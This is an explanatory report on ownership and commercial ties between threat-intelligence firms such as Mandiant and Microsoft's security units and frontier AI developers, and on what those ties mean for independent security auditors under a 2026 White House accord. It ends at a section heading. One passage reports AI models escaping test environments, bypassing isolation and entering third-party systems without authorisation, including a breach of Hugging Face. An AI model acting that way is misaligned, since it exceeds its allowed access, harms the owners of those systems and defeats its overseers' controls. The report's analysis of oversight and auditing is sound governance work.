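# Ownership ties between threat-intelligence firms and frontier AI developers

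## What threat-intelligence firms do and why AI developers need them as assessors

Threat intelligence is evidence about who attacks computer networks, how they do it and what they want. Security firms gather it from the break-ins they investigate and from telemetry, the technical data produced by the systems they run or protect. A company that finds an intruder in its network calls in an incident-response firm to find out how the intruder got in and what they took, and to remove them. A small number of firms do this regularly against state actors, meaning hacking groups that a government runs or directs. Mandiant, which Google bought in 2022, is probably the best known of them, and Microsoft also runs a large threat-intelligence operation.

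Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, now need outsiders to judge their security, and threat-intelligence firms are the natural candidates. But several of these firms belong to companies that build frontier AI, hold shares in its developers or rent computing capacity to them. Anyone choosing an assessor or deciding how far to trust its report has to judge how much these ties matter, which depends partly on what threat-intelligence firms know that other assessors do not.

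### From first alert to attribution

The public record of the 2020 SolarWinds case is unusually full and covers every stage of an investigation. The case came to light at FireEye, which then owned Mandiant. FireEye's security staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone for approving remote logins to an employee's account. They asked the employee, who knew nothing about it.

An alert like that may turn out to be trivial, so investigators first find out how far the problem reaches. They collect login records, network logs and copies of disks and memory, and put every trace on a single timeline that shows which accounts the intruder used, which machines those accounts touched, and in what order. They often leave the intruder alone while they do this, because an intruder who finds one way in closed will switch to another, one the investigators may not have found yet.

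Then they work backwards to the point of entry. At FireEye, the earliest traces led to a server running Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. Analysts took the program apart and found a backdoor inside a genuine, digitally signed update. The intruders had broken into SolarWinds and planted the backdoor before the update went out. SolarWinds later estimated that up to 18,000 customers might have installed the update. FireEye disclosed the theft of its tools for simulating attacks on 8 December 2020, and the backdoor five days later. Removing such an intruder means closing every known way in at about the same time, replacing any passwords and keys they may have copied, and rebuilding the machines that can no longer be trusted.

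Attribution, or identifying who was responsible, usually takes longest. Analysts compare the malware, servers, working hours and choice of victims with those in earlier cases, so a firm needs a long file of such cases. FireEye provisionally labeled the intruders UNC2452 because it could not match them to a group it knew. The US government named Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021. Mandiant merged UNC2452 into APT29, its name for a group it connects with that service, a year later.

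A checklist would have given a misleading picture of the victims' security. Organisations are commonly required to install suppliers' updates promptly, and one that did so in the spring of 2020 would have passed an audit of its update policy despite having installed the backdoor. The update had a valid signature. The malware then lay dormant for up to two weeks before contacting its operators, which helped it evade automated tests that watch a new program for a few minutes. People who investigate such cases learn which controls a state actor bypasses, how long it is prepared to wait and what it tries after a first failure. That knowledge goes out of date, so it matters whether a firm's cases are recent.

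Threat-intelligence firms' evidence is biased towards intrusions that somebody detected, and the most skilful thefts may never be investigated. Much of what investigators have watched states steal is mail, credentials, designs and source code, so their judgement of how safe an AI model is from theft rests partly on analogy.

### What a state would take, and who can judge the risk

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them takes a great deal of computing power and money, but they are stored as files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. A government that obtained them would save the cost of training. It could run the model on its own machines, out of the developer's sight, and could weaken the safeguards by training the model further. The developer could not take the copy back. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues,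 lists 38 ways of attacking the weights, including stolen credentials, bribed employees, physical intrusion and compromised suppliers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine four categories of risk: information security (which includes model theft), deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, and social effects such as addiction. But people in the security business use "audit" and "assessment" loosely, so a buyer may well misunderstand which service they have ordered.

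| Job | Question | Evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating a break-in | What happened, who did it and what did they take? | Logs, disk copies and malware from the network | Whether a different attack would succeed |
| Testing defences by simulated attack | Can this team reach the target under the agreed rules? | The record of the attempt | What an attacker with more time and no rules could do |
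| Auditing against a standard | Do the listed controls exist and work? | Documents, interviews, samples of records | Whether the list fits the attackers |
| Judging resistance to a state actor | Could a determined government get the weights? | The other three kinds, plus knowledge of past operations | How far the judgement is right |

Security firms use "red-teaming" to mean a simulated attack in which a red team tries to break into the company, while AI researchers use it to mean attempts to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a partnership that includes the AI researchers' kind of red-teaming, along with tests of the models' safeguards and of their alignment, roughly whether they pursue the aims their developer intended. A developer can therefore truthfully announce that outsiders have red-teamed its models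 even if none of them has tried to reach the weights.

Brundage and colleagues described four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out any significant deception by the company. They judged the top two levels not yet feasible and placed the best current practice at the first. They also warned that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems keep changing. An audit certificate is therefore weak evidence about a patient attacker, even if the auditor worked honestly and well.

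There is no agreed procedure for the last job in the table, judging whether a state could succeed. The assessor has to specify an attacker (which government, how much effort, over how many months) and estimate how that attacker would fare against the defences. Two competent assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Experience and good faith matter most here, since outsiders can hardly check a judgement that draws on confidential cases. An assessor with an interest in the result could change the wording of a report considerably before anyone noticed.

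### Three grades of tie

Such an interest can arise in three ways.

- An ownership tie exists where the security firm and an AI developer, or the developer's cloud partner, belong to the same company. Google owns Mandiant and also trains the Gemini models.
- An equity tie exists where the security firm or its owner holds shares in a developer without owning it, or the reverse. Microsoft, with its threat-intelligence operation, holds a stake in OpenAI.
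- A commercial tie is a contract, partnership or privileged access without shares. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy that also sells security services, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

A cloud partner is a company that supplies a developer with computing capacity and usually also sells the developer's models or invests in the developer. The definition includes cloud partners because their data centres may store the developer's model weights. A security firm that shares an owner with the cloud partner would then be judging its own parent's defences as well as the developer's.

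Commercial ties are the hardest to set a limit on. Every assessor whom a developer pays has at least one contract with it, the one for the assessment, so the grade is useful only for business beyond that. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets roughly this limit. The signatories asked that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern their evaluators, that the two have no "other significant commercial business", and that no payment depend on the findings. Their minimum list does not mention shareholdings, but Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

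The same update lists Accenture among Anthropic's evaluators. A billion-dollar commitment on each side may or may not be compatible with the letter, depending on whether it counts as part of the evaluation or as a business alongside it. Both readings seem defensible. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

The effect of a tie also depends on which developer the firm is assessing. A developer is a partner lab if the assessor's owner has a financial interest in its success, as Microsoft has in OpenAI's. A rival lab competes with the assessor's owner, as OpenAI competes with Google. One lab can be both. Google has invested in Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. The obvious worry with a partner is that the assessor will be lenient. It might also exaggerate a rival's weaknesses, or what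 it learns about the rival might reach its owner.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

These distinctions have become urgent because several developers are now choosing auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. By December the White House was calling Musk's company SpaceX.

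Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, so they have not promised under it to bring in an outside auditor for their own models. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos did attend the lunch at which the executives agreed it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic. The accord's reported terms do not prevent a signatory from hiring Microsoft's or Amazon's security staff as its auditor.

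The commitments themselves are short. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) set them out as four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
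3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" carries out independent assessments of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord's signatories promise independent assessments, but the text gives little detail about the auditor's independence. This was Avani Desai's main objection when she wrote about the accord in November. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that the agreement does not define who qualifies to conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She gave the example of an evaluator that helps to design the controls, then accepts a narrow scope, tests those controls and issues a favourable report.

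Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and would presumably gain from rules that favoured accredited assessors. The article's note on its author makes this interest easy to see. It is a reason to be cautious about her remedies, which include minimum qualifications and disclosure of conflicts, but it only slightly weakens the objection, because the terms that Webindia123 reported do not define independence. Desai also wrote that technical evaluators and assurance professionals bring different skills, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. She did not discuss experience of investigating state hackers, which is another skill.

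The accord has a second gap, which may be the more serious one for the theft of weights. Its four layers, as reported, do not mention outsiders breaking in to take a model, so a developer could keep every promise in the accord without its auditor checking whether a state could steal the weights. The first layer covers what a developer's models might do to other people's systems. Mascellino connected that wording with disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered third-party systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, noted that the OpenAI model behind a breach of the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

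The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to form an internal team by that date and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They promised only to aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same January date.

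The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards that apply to the controls under audit, so the terms of the engagement may settle much of what the audit covers. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The pledges remain voluntary, and the accord carries no penalties.

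Four weeks is little time to find an assessor, examine its ties and negotiate its access to a developer's most closely guarded systems, so companies are likely to turn to firms they already work with. By mid-October Anthropic had begun to give METR staff access like that of its own employees, and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. METR, a nonprofit, focuses on evaluating frontier models and SecureBio on biological risk, and neither is known mainly for investigating state hackers.

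An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor that a developer hires this December could have a year's knowledge of its systems by then, which would make it a strong candidate for the required audits if it meets the law's conditions. If the developer overlooks an ownership tie to that auditor in the December rush, the tie could then last for years.

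## Tracing Mandiant's owner and what Google holds in AI developers

Kevin Mandia, a former US Air Force officer, founded the consultancy in 2004 that later became Mandiant. For most of the years since 2013, Mandiant has belonged to a company that also sells other products, at first security appliances and now cloud computing and AI models. Each change of owner gave a different group of clients reason to ask whether Mandiant's investigators had conflicts of interest.

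### From the APT1 report to Google

Mandiant was still a private company in February 2013, when it published the report that made it widely known. In it, the firm traced a hacking group it called APT1 to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army and described thefts from 141 organisations since 2006. China denied the accusation. Mandiant made its money from investigations and some software for conducting them, so it had little financial interest in whose firewalls or antivirus programs its clients used.

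FireEye bought Mandiant at the end of 2013 for about $1 billion. FireEye made appliances that opened suspicious files inside an isolated virtual computer to see what they did. After the sale, Mandiant's investigators often worked in networks where a competitor's product had missed the intruder, and FireEye sold a replacement. Mandiant's founder, Kevin Mandia, became FireEye's chief executive in 2016 and still held the job when the company disclosed the SolarWinds intrusion. Readers of FireEye's account of that intrusion had to bear in mind that the company also sold defensive products.

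In June 2021 FireEye agreed to sell its products business and the FireEye name to a group led by the private equity firm Symphony Technology Group for $1.2 billion. The announcement described the remaining company as "controls-agnostic", meaning that its software and consultants would work with any maker's security products. This neutrality was a commercial advantage as well as a principle, because the company could now sell to every product maker's customers. The sale closed in October 2021, and the remaining company took the name Mandiant. It agreed to sell itself to Google five months later, and its independence ended six months after that.

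Google announced its purchase of Mandiant on 8 March 2022 at $23 a share, or about $5.4 billion. SecurityWeek's *Google Debuts New Security Products, Hyping AI and Mandiant Expertise* later put the price at $5.6 billion. A month before the announcement, the press reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's backer, was considering a bid. The US Justice Department closed its antitrust review of the Google deal in July, and Google completed the purchase on 12 September 2022. Google promised to keep the Mandiant name.

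These assurances concerned neutrality between makers of security products. Nobody had much reason in 2022 to ask for neutrality between AI developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven weeks after Google completed the purchase, and the press first reported a Google investment in Anthropic, of about $300 million, in February 2023. The "controls-agnostic" promise is still of some use to a developer that runs Microsoft's security software and wants to know whether it works, but it has no bearing on whether Google's employees can fairly judge OpenAI. Mandia stepped down as Mandiant's head in 2024, so his statements are a weak guide to what the present managers would do.

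### Mandiant inside Google Cloud

Google has since divided Mandiant. Mandiant Consulting does incident response and paid assessments. The analysts who wrote Mandiant's threat reports joined Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracked government hackers targeting Google's users, to form the Google Threat Intelligence Group.

Both units are part of Google Cloud, the division that rents computing capacity to AI developers and sells Gemini to businesses. The heads of Google Cloud and Google DeepMind, the laboratory that trains Gemini, both report to the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Mandiant's consultants and Gemini's developers therefore have no common manager below the chief executive, but the consultants' own division has a commercial interest in Gemini's success.

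Google said in 2024 that Mandiant's staff handled about 1,100 breach investigations a year, and SecurityWeek noted that the firm's latest annual report drew on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Google planned in 2024 to combine what those investigators learn with telemetry from its own users' devices and malware samples from VirusTotal, its file-scanning service, and to sell the result to companies defending their networks. It built Gemini into the product to analyse suspicious code and summarise findings. Before giving Mandiant access to its logs, a developer that competes with Gemini would want to know which of those systems its data would pass through. Security firms normally remove a client's identity before reusing what they learn, but there are so few frontier developers that the client might still be identifiable.

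Mandiant already sells an assessment for AI systems. Its consultants work out who might attack a client's AI system and how, check the safeguards around training data, and review applications built on AI models, according to Google Cloud's *Mandiant AI Security Consulting Solutions*. They also attack models in live use to test whether the client's security staff notice. A brochure for the same service, Google Cloud's *AI Security Consulting Portfolio*, also lists a "crown jewels assessment", which examines the assets whose loss would harm the client most. At a frontier developer, these would presumably include the model weights. But Google wrote both descriptions mainly for businesses that use AI, and neither mentions the theft of weights by a state. A developer that wanted Mandiant to assess that threat would have to commission the work specially.

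The consultants assess clients against Google's Secure AI Framework and a risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Their advice draws on Google's experience of protecting its own AI systems, and the red teams include Google staff. The consultants also help customers introduce Gemini Enterprise, a Google product.

Google Cloud describes no barrier between this service and Google's AI business, such as a separate reporting line or a rule on who may see a client's evidence. It presents their closeness as a selling point, which is partly justified because Google is one of the few organisations that have had to defend frontier model weights against governments. For a developer that competes with Google, that closeness is the main concern. Client contracts presumably contain confidentiality terms, but readers of a finished assessment could not check them.

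### The stake in Anthropic

Google owns Google DeepMind outright, but determining what it holds in Anthropic requires several documents, some only weeks old.

Anthropic's final prospectus puts Google's stake after the stock-market listing at 13.4% and Amazon's at 14.6%, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The most widely reported figure for Google, 13.7%, is out of date. It comes from the preliminary prospectus, which EconoTimes covered in *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) the day before trading began. That projection assumed a price of $74 a share, at which the further $10 billion Google had agreed to invest would buy about 135 million shares. Google's stake is lower because Anthropic sold the shares at $83, so the $10 billion bought only about 120 million, and because the public offering grew.

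Those percentages exclude the shares that the underwriters, the banks running the sale, had an option to buy. The banks bought all 147 million, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed on 20 November. Anthropic's last private round valued it at $965 billion, with investors paying the equivalent of $58.90 a share, which implies roughly 16 billion shares. The additional shares would therefore reduce Google's portion by about a tenth of a percentage point, to 13.3%. Google's stake would have been worth close to $130 billion at the earlier valuation, and buyers in November paid about 40% more per share.

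Google holds what Anthropic calls Class N stock. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Class N shares have no vote, except where the law requires one.
- They generally turn into ordinary Class A shares, with one vote each, when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.
- In every other respect they are identical to Class A shares, so they carry the same claim on profits.

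*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Google's agreement with Anthropic also caps Google's ownership at 14.99%. If the November purchase had taken Google over that cap, the agreement allowed it to put the remaining money into a note instead, so the cap limits Google's shares more tightly than its financial exposure.

Google cannot use these shares to elect Anthropic's directors. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects the majority of the board. This gives some protection against Google using a shareholder vote to steer Anthropic's choice of assessor, but very little against a Google-owned assessor being lenient. If a damning security report drove customers away from Anthropic, Google would lose the same amount per share with or without voting rights.

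Google's contracts with Anthropic may give it more leverage than its shares do. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) found from documents filed with the prospectus that an earlier agreement lets Google tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue. Zinner reported that $10 billion of conditional Google financing remains after the November purchase, but cautioned that having such rights does not prove a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

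Anthropic's computing contract requires it to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, or about $16.5 billion a year, and to pay the difference if it spends less, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The minimum excludes additional capacity on TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031. Google also resells Anthropic's models. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but that figure does not separate Google from Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic wrote in its filing that the three companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in EconoTimes).

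Anthropic can end the computing contract if Google commits a material breach and fails to fix it, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). If Mandiant's consultants examined Anthropic's systems in Google's data centres and concluded that a government could copy the weights from them, their report might help Anthropic argue that Google had broken the contract. That would depend on how the contract defines a breach, but Google would have a legal reason to care how the report was worded.

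### The stake in SpaceX, which owns xAI

Alphabet invested $900 million in SpaceX in 2015, when SpaceX was a rocket company with no involvement in AI models. The holding became an interest in a frontier AI developer in February 2026, when SpaceX acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok models. Mandiant and Google acquired this tie without taking any action, so an assessor's statement that it has no ties is accurate only as of its date.

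SpaceX listed its shares in June, and Alphabet valued its holding at $94.1 billion in its quarterly report the next month (Dina, 2026, *Google reveals it holds $94.1bn in SpaceX shares*). BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s SpaceX bet grows 100-fold over a decade to US$94 billion* (2026) reported that a separate filing gave the number of shares as 551.2 million. That is about 5% of SpaceX. By 30 September Alphabet had slightly more shares, about 555 million, but they were worth $83.7 billion because the price had fallen. These latest figures come from *Alphabet Q3持仓出炉* (2026), an account of the third-quarter filing by the Chinese financial site 金融界.

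The stake is large enough to affect Alphabet's results. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Alphabet's SpaceX Bet Wiped 55 Cents Off Its Earnings*, Alphabet's investments in shares lost $8.7 billion on paper in the third quarter, mostly because of SpaceX. This reduced earnings by $0.55 a share, from what would have been $2.67. Alphabet also could not easily remove the conflict by selling, because in July restrictions on early sales covered the entire $94.1 billion, and for $14.1 billion of it they last through the third quarter of 2027.

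Google also rents about 110,000 Nvidia chips in xAI's data centres from SpaceX for $920 million a month, under a contract that runs from October 2026 to June 2029, as reported in Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*. If Mandiant assessed xAI's security, it would be judging a company that its owner, Google, has invested in and depends on as a supplier. Google would have good reason to want an honest assessment of those data centres but much less reason to want it published.

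Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, and Cape Fear Advisors calculated that a year of the committed payments equals about 63% of SpaceX's revenue. Serious damage to Anthropic's business could therefore reduce the value of Google's stakes in both companies.

### Contracts with OpenAI, Meta and others

Google has no known shareholding in OpenAI or Meta, whose models compete with Google's Gemini, but it sells computing capacity to both companies. OpenAI began using Google Cloud in 2025. In August 2025, Meta signed a six-year cloud contract with Google that press reports valued at more than $10 billion.

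OpenAI probably depends on Google much less than Anthropic does. AIStockWire counted $730.4 billion in signed computing contracts for OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Google could lose OpenAI's business without much harm, so the customer relationship by itself gives Mandiant little reason to be lenient with OpenAI. Any bias would perhaps more likely come from a wish to see a competitor embarrassed.

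Two figures in Alphabet's third-quarter report suggest that Google may have many smaller ties to AI companies beyond the well-known ones. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet had $567.7 billion of contracted future revenue, including $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. Alphabet had also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar backing for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Google may have to pay if the tenants of such a data centre cannot, so it has a reason to want an AI developer that rents one to stay solvent, even if Google owns none of the developer's shares.

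### Which filing answers which question

Alphabet's 2026 filings refer to "a private company" and never name Anthropic, so Anthropic's filings are the place to look for its ties to Google. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus of 10 November with everything its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed that year. It found eighteen ties, counting Google's shares and its cloud contract separately. Both sides named the tie in only four cases, and neither of Google's was among them.

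| Question | Where the answer is | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How many shares of a listed developer does Alphabet hold? | Alphabet's Form 13F, within six weeks of each quarter's end | Private holdings, limits on selling, trades since the quarter ended |
| What is the holding worth, and can Alphabet sell it? | Alphabet's quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | The names of some companies |
| What percentage of Anthropic does Google own? | Anthropic's final prospectus | Changes since the listing |
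| What must Anthropic pay Google? | The obligations section of the same prospectus | Later capacity that exists only as an estimate |
| What are the terms of Google's funding? | The contracts filed with the prospectus | Chip prices and revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out |
| What does OpenAI buy from Google? | No filing by OpenAI, which is not listed | Price, length and terms |

Ehsan, a financial journalist, wrote at the end of October that Alphabet had not disclosed how many SpaceX shares it held, but its August 13F had already given the number. The mistake is easy to make, because Alphabet's earnings release did not name the company, and only the finance chief's remarks to analysts linked the loss to SpaceX.

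The gap for Anthropic could widen. Form 13F covers only shares that trade on an exchange. Class N shares do not, so Google's stake may not appear in Alphabet's 13F even though Anthropic is now listed. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that Anthropic's sections on major holders and related parties count only voting securities, so Google's shares fall outside those too. The 13.4% in the prospectus may be the last precise public figure for some time, and a developer or regulator who needs a newer one may have to ask Google.

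US securities rules let a company black out terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material to investors. The blacked-out revenue targets behind Google's funding may well be immaterial to someone buying Anthropic's shares, but they matter more to someone asking whether a bad security report could drive away Anthropic's customers and so change what Google has to pay.

### Where each developer stands

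The table sorts the six signatories of the White House accord, along with Microsoft and Amazon, by how they are connected to Mandiant through Google. "Customer" means a customer of Google Cloud. Any of these companies may also have hired Mandiant directly, but Mandiant does not publish a client list.

| Developer | Relation to Mandiant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Sibling | Alphabet owns both |
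| Anthropic | Partner lab, rival lab and customer | Google holds about 13.4%, provides computing capacity and sells competing models |
| xAI | Partner lab and rival lab | Alphabet holds about 5% of its owner, SpaceX, and Google rents its data centres |
| OpenAI | Rival lab and customer | It competes with Gemini and rents capacity from Google |
| Meta | Rival lab and customer | It competes with Gemini and rents capacity from Google |
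| Microsoft | Rival lab | It competes in models and in cloud computing |
| Amazon | Rival lab | It competes in models and in cloud computing |
| Nvidia | Rival and supplier | Its chips compete with Google's TPUs, and Google also uses them |

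## Tracing Microsoft's and Amazon's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Google bought Mandiant, but Microsoft and Amazon built their threat-intelligence teams from their own security staff, so no change of ownership prompted clients to ask about conflicts of interest. Both companies now hold shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. They also rent computing capacity to both developers, so they provide part of the security an assessor would have to judge.

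### Microsoft's security units

The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center, or MSTIC, tracks state actors and gives them names taken from the weather. Groups that it links to Russia are Blizzards, and Chinese groups are Typhoons. Midnight Blizzard is its name for APT29, the group behind the SolarWinds intrusion. A second team, Microsoft Incident Response, investigates break-ins for paying clients and helps them remove the intruders. Many people in the industry still call it DART, after its earlier name, the Detection and Response Team.

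Few competitors can match the telemetry behind these teams. Windows, Outlook, the Defender security software and the service through which other companies' employees log in all send technical data to Microsoft. The company reported in 2025 that it processed more than 100 trillion security signals a day. That figure means little by itself, since a single login can count as a signal, but the breadth of the data lets Microsoft search more widely during an investigation. After finding a server that an intruder controls, an independent firm can look for traces of it in its clients' networks, while Microsoft can look at a large share of the world's companies, including in data from before anyone knew that the server mattered.

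The SolarWinds case shows the value of Microsoft's threat intelligence. The intruders went beyond the initial backdoor at only a few of the organisations that had installed it. Within days of FireEye's disclosure, Microsoft had identified more than 40 of its customers among those few. Two weeks later, it disclosed that the intruders had also viewed some of its source code.

AI developers mostly train models on Linux machines, where Microsoft sees little unless it runs the data centre or the developer has installed Microsoft's software. Microsoft also sees little of what happens inside another company's cloud.

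### Defending Microsoft while investigating for clients

Microsoft's threat-intelligence experts also directly support the company's own security work, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to June 2026. The chief information security officer, who leads that work, reports to the head of Cloud + AI, the group that includes Microsoft's cloud, Azure. A different executive runs Microsoft Security, so not every reporting line passes through the cloud business.

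The annual report also describes how a state actor got into Microsoft in November 2023. The intruders tried common passwords on many accounts until they got into an old test account, moved from there to employees' email, and used what they read to reach source code and internal systems. Microsoft identified them at the time as Midnight Blizzard, and it still warns investors that the group could use the stolen information in new attempts. Its analysts therefore know one of the most capable state actors from both clients' cases and their employer's own network. That experience is valuable for an assessor, but the breach also gives Microsoft a reputation to protect whenever the same methods might work against a client.

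MSTIC also depends more on Microsoft than Mandiant does on Google. If Microsoft sold MSTIC, the unit would lose the telemetry behind much of its reputation, whereas Mandiant's consultants would keep most of their skills and many of their clients if Google sold Mandiant, as they did after parting from FireEye's products business. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Microsoft's security units earn, either, because the company's breakdown of revenue by product has no line for security.

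### The agreements with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have been partners since 2019, and their present terms come from two agreements made six months apart. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) announced the earlier one, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft's stake came to roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. That percentage is "as converted", meaning it counts every security that could turn into shares as if it already had. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) set out the later agreement.

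Some of the October terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work. Others concerned OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
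| Where OpenAI may offer its products | The API only on Azure, other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until an expert panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| Computing capacity | OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |

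On 27 February 2026, between the two agreements, OpenAI (2026) published a *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft*, which said that OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon changed nothing and that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive. The April agreement ended that exclusivity. If an assessor had used the latest public statement to describe its ties in March, its description would have been out of date by May.

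One part of the October agreement bears directly on the theft of model weights. It separated OpenAI's research methods from its other intellectual property and gave Microsoft rights to the methods only until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The definition of research methods excludes model weights, model architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. The April announcement gave Microsoft no new rights to research methods but confirmed its licence to models and products through 2032.

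A government that wants OpenAI's weights might therefore try to take them from Microsoft. An assessment limited to OpenAI's own offices, staff and accounts could miss that route, so the assessor would need to know how many copies Microsoft holds and who can open them. The two companies' announcements do not cover this. An assessor from Microsoft would be investigating its own company as a possible source of a leak.

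OpenAI and Microsoft also work together on security. The April announcement lists AI in cybersecurity among their joint projects, and in 2024 Microsoft's threat analysts and OpenAI jointly identified state actors using OpenAI's models. Partly because of this work, Microsoft's analysts may well understand OpenAI's adversaries better than most outsiders do, but they would be assessing a company they already work with.

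### What OpenAI is worth to Microsoft

Microsoft's annual report put its interest in OpenAI at about 25% on an as-converted basis. That is down from 27%, a figure still common in accounts of the partnership, because OpenAI raised money from other investors.

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including OpenAI's revenue-share payments. That was about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported on an analysis that attributed around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. The 70% figure is an estimate, because Microsoft's accounts have no separate line for AI, but it gives a better idea than the 7% of what the managers of the AI business stand to lose.

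OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, equal to three months of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI that year. By then, Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it had committed to invest. Microsoft's stake was worth about ten times the full commitment at the October valuation.

Microsoft's annual report shows a pre-tax gain of $6.5 billion from OpenAI, after a loss of $4.8 billion the year before. The gain came mainly from dilution. Other investors' money enlarged OpenAI's net assets, so Microsoft's share was worth more even though its percentage fell. Such swings are a poor guide to OpenAI's business, so the size of the stake and the sales are more useful to an assessor's client than one year's profit or loss.

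Microsoft's contracted future revenue from business customers rose by 84% during the year, to $678 billion. OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of Azure services would account for most of the roughly $310 billion increase if Microsoft counted the contract in full.

If a security report drove customers away from OpenAI, Microsoft could lose part of the value of its shares and some of this cloud revenue. The effect on the revenue share is harder to predict because of the cap. If OpenAI still reached the cap before 2030 despite weaker sales, Microsoft would receive the same total, but later.

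Microsoft treats OpenAI as a related party in its accounts and gave this as its reason for disclosing the $24.1 billion. It uses an accounting method meant for companies over which an investor has significant influence but not control. In 2025, the UK's competition regulator also found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

### Microsoft as a partner and rival of both labs

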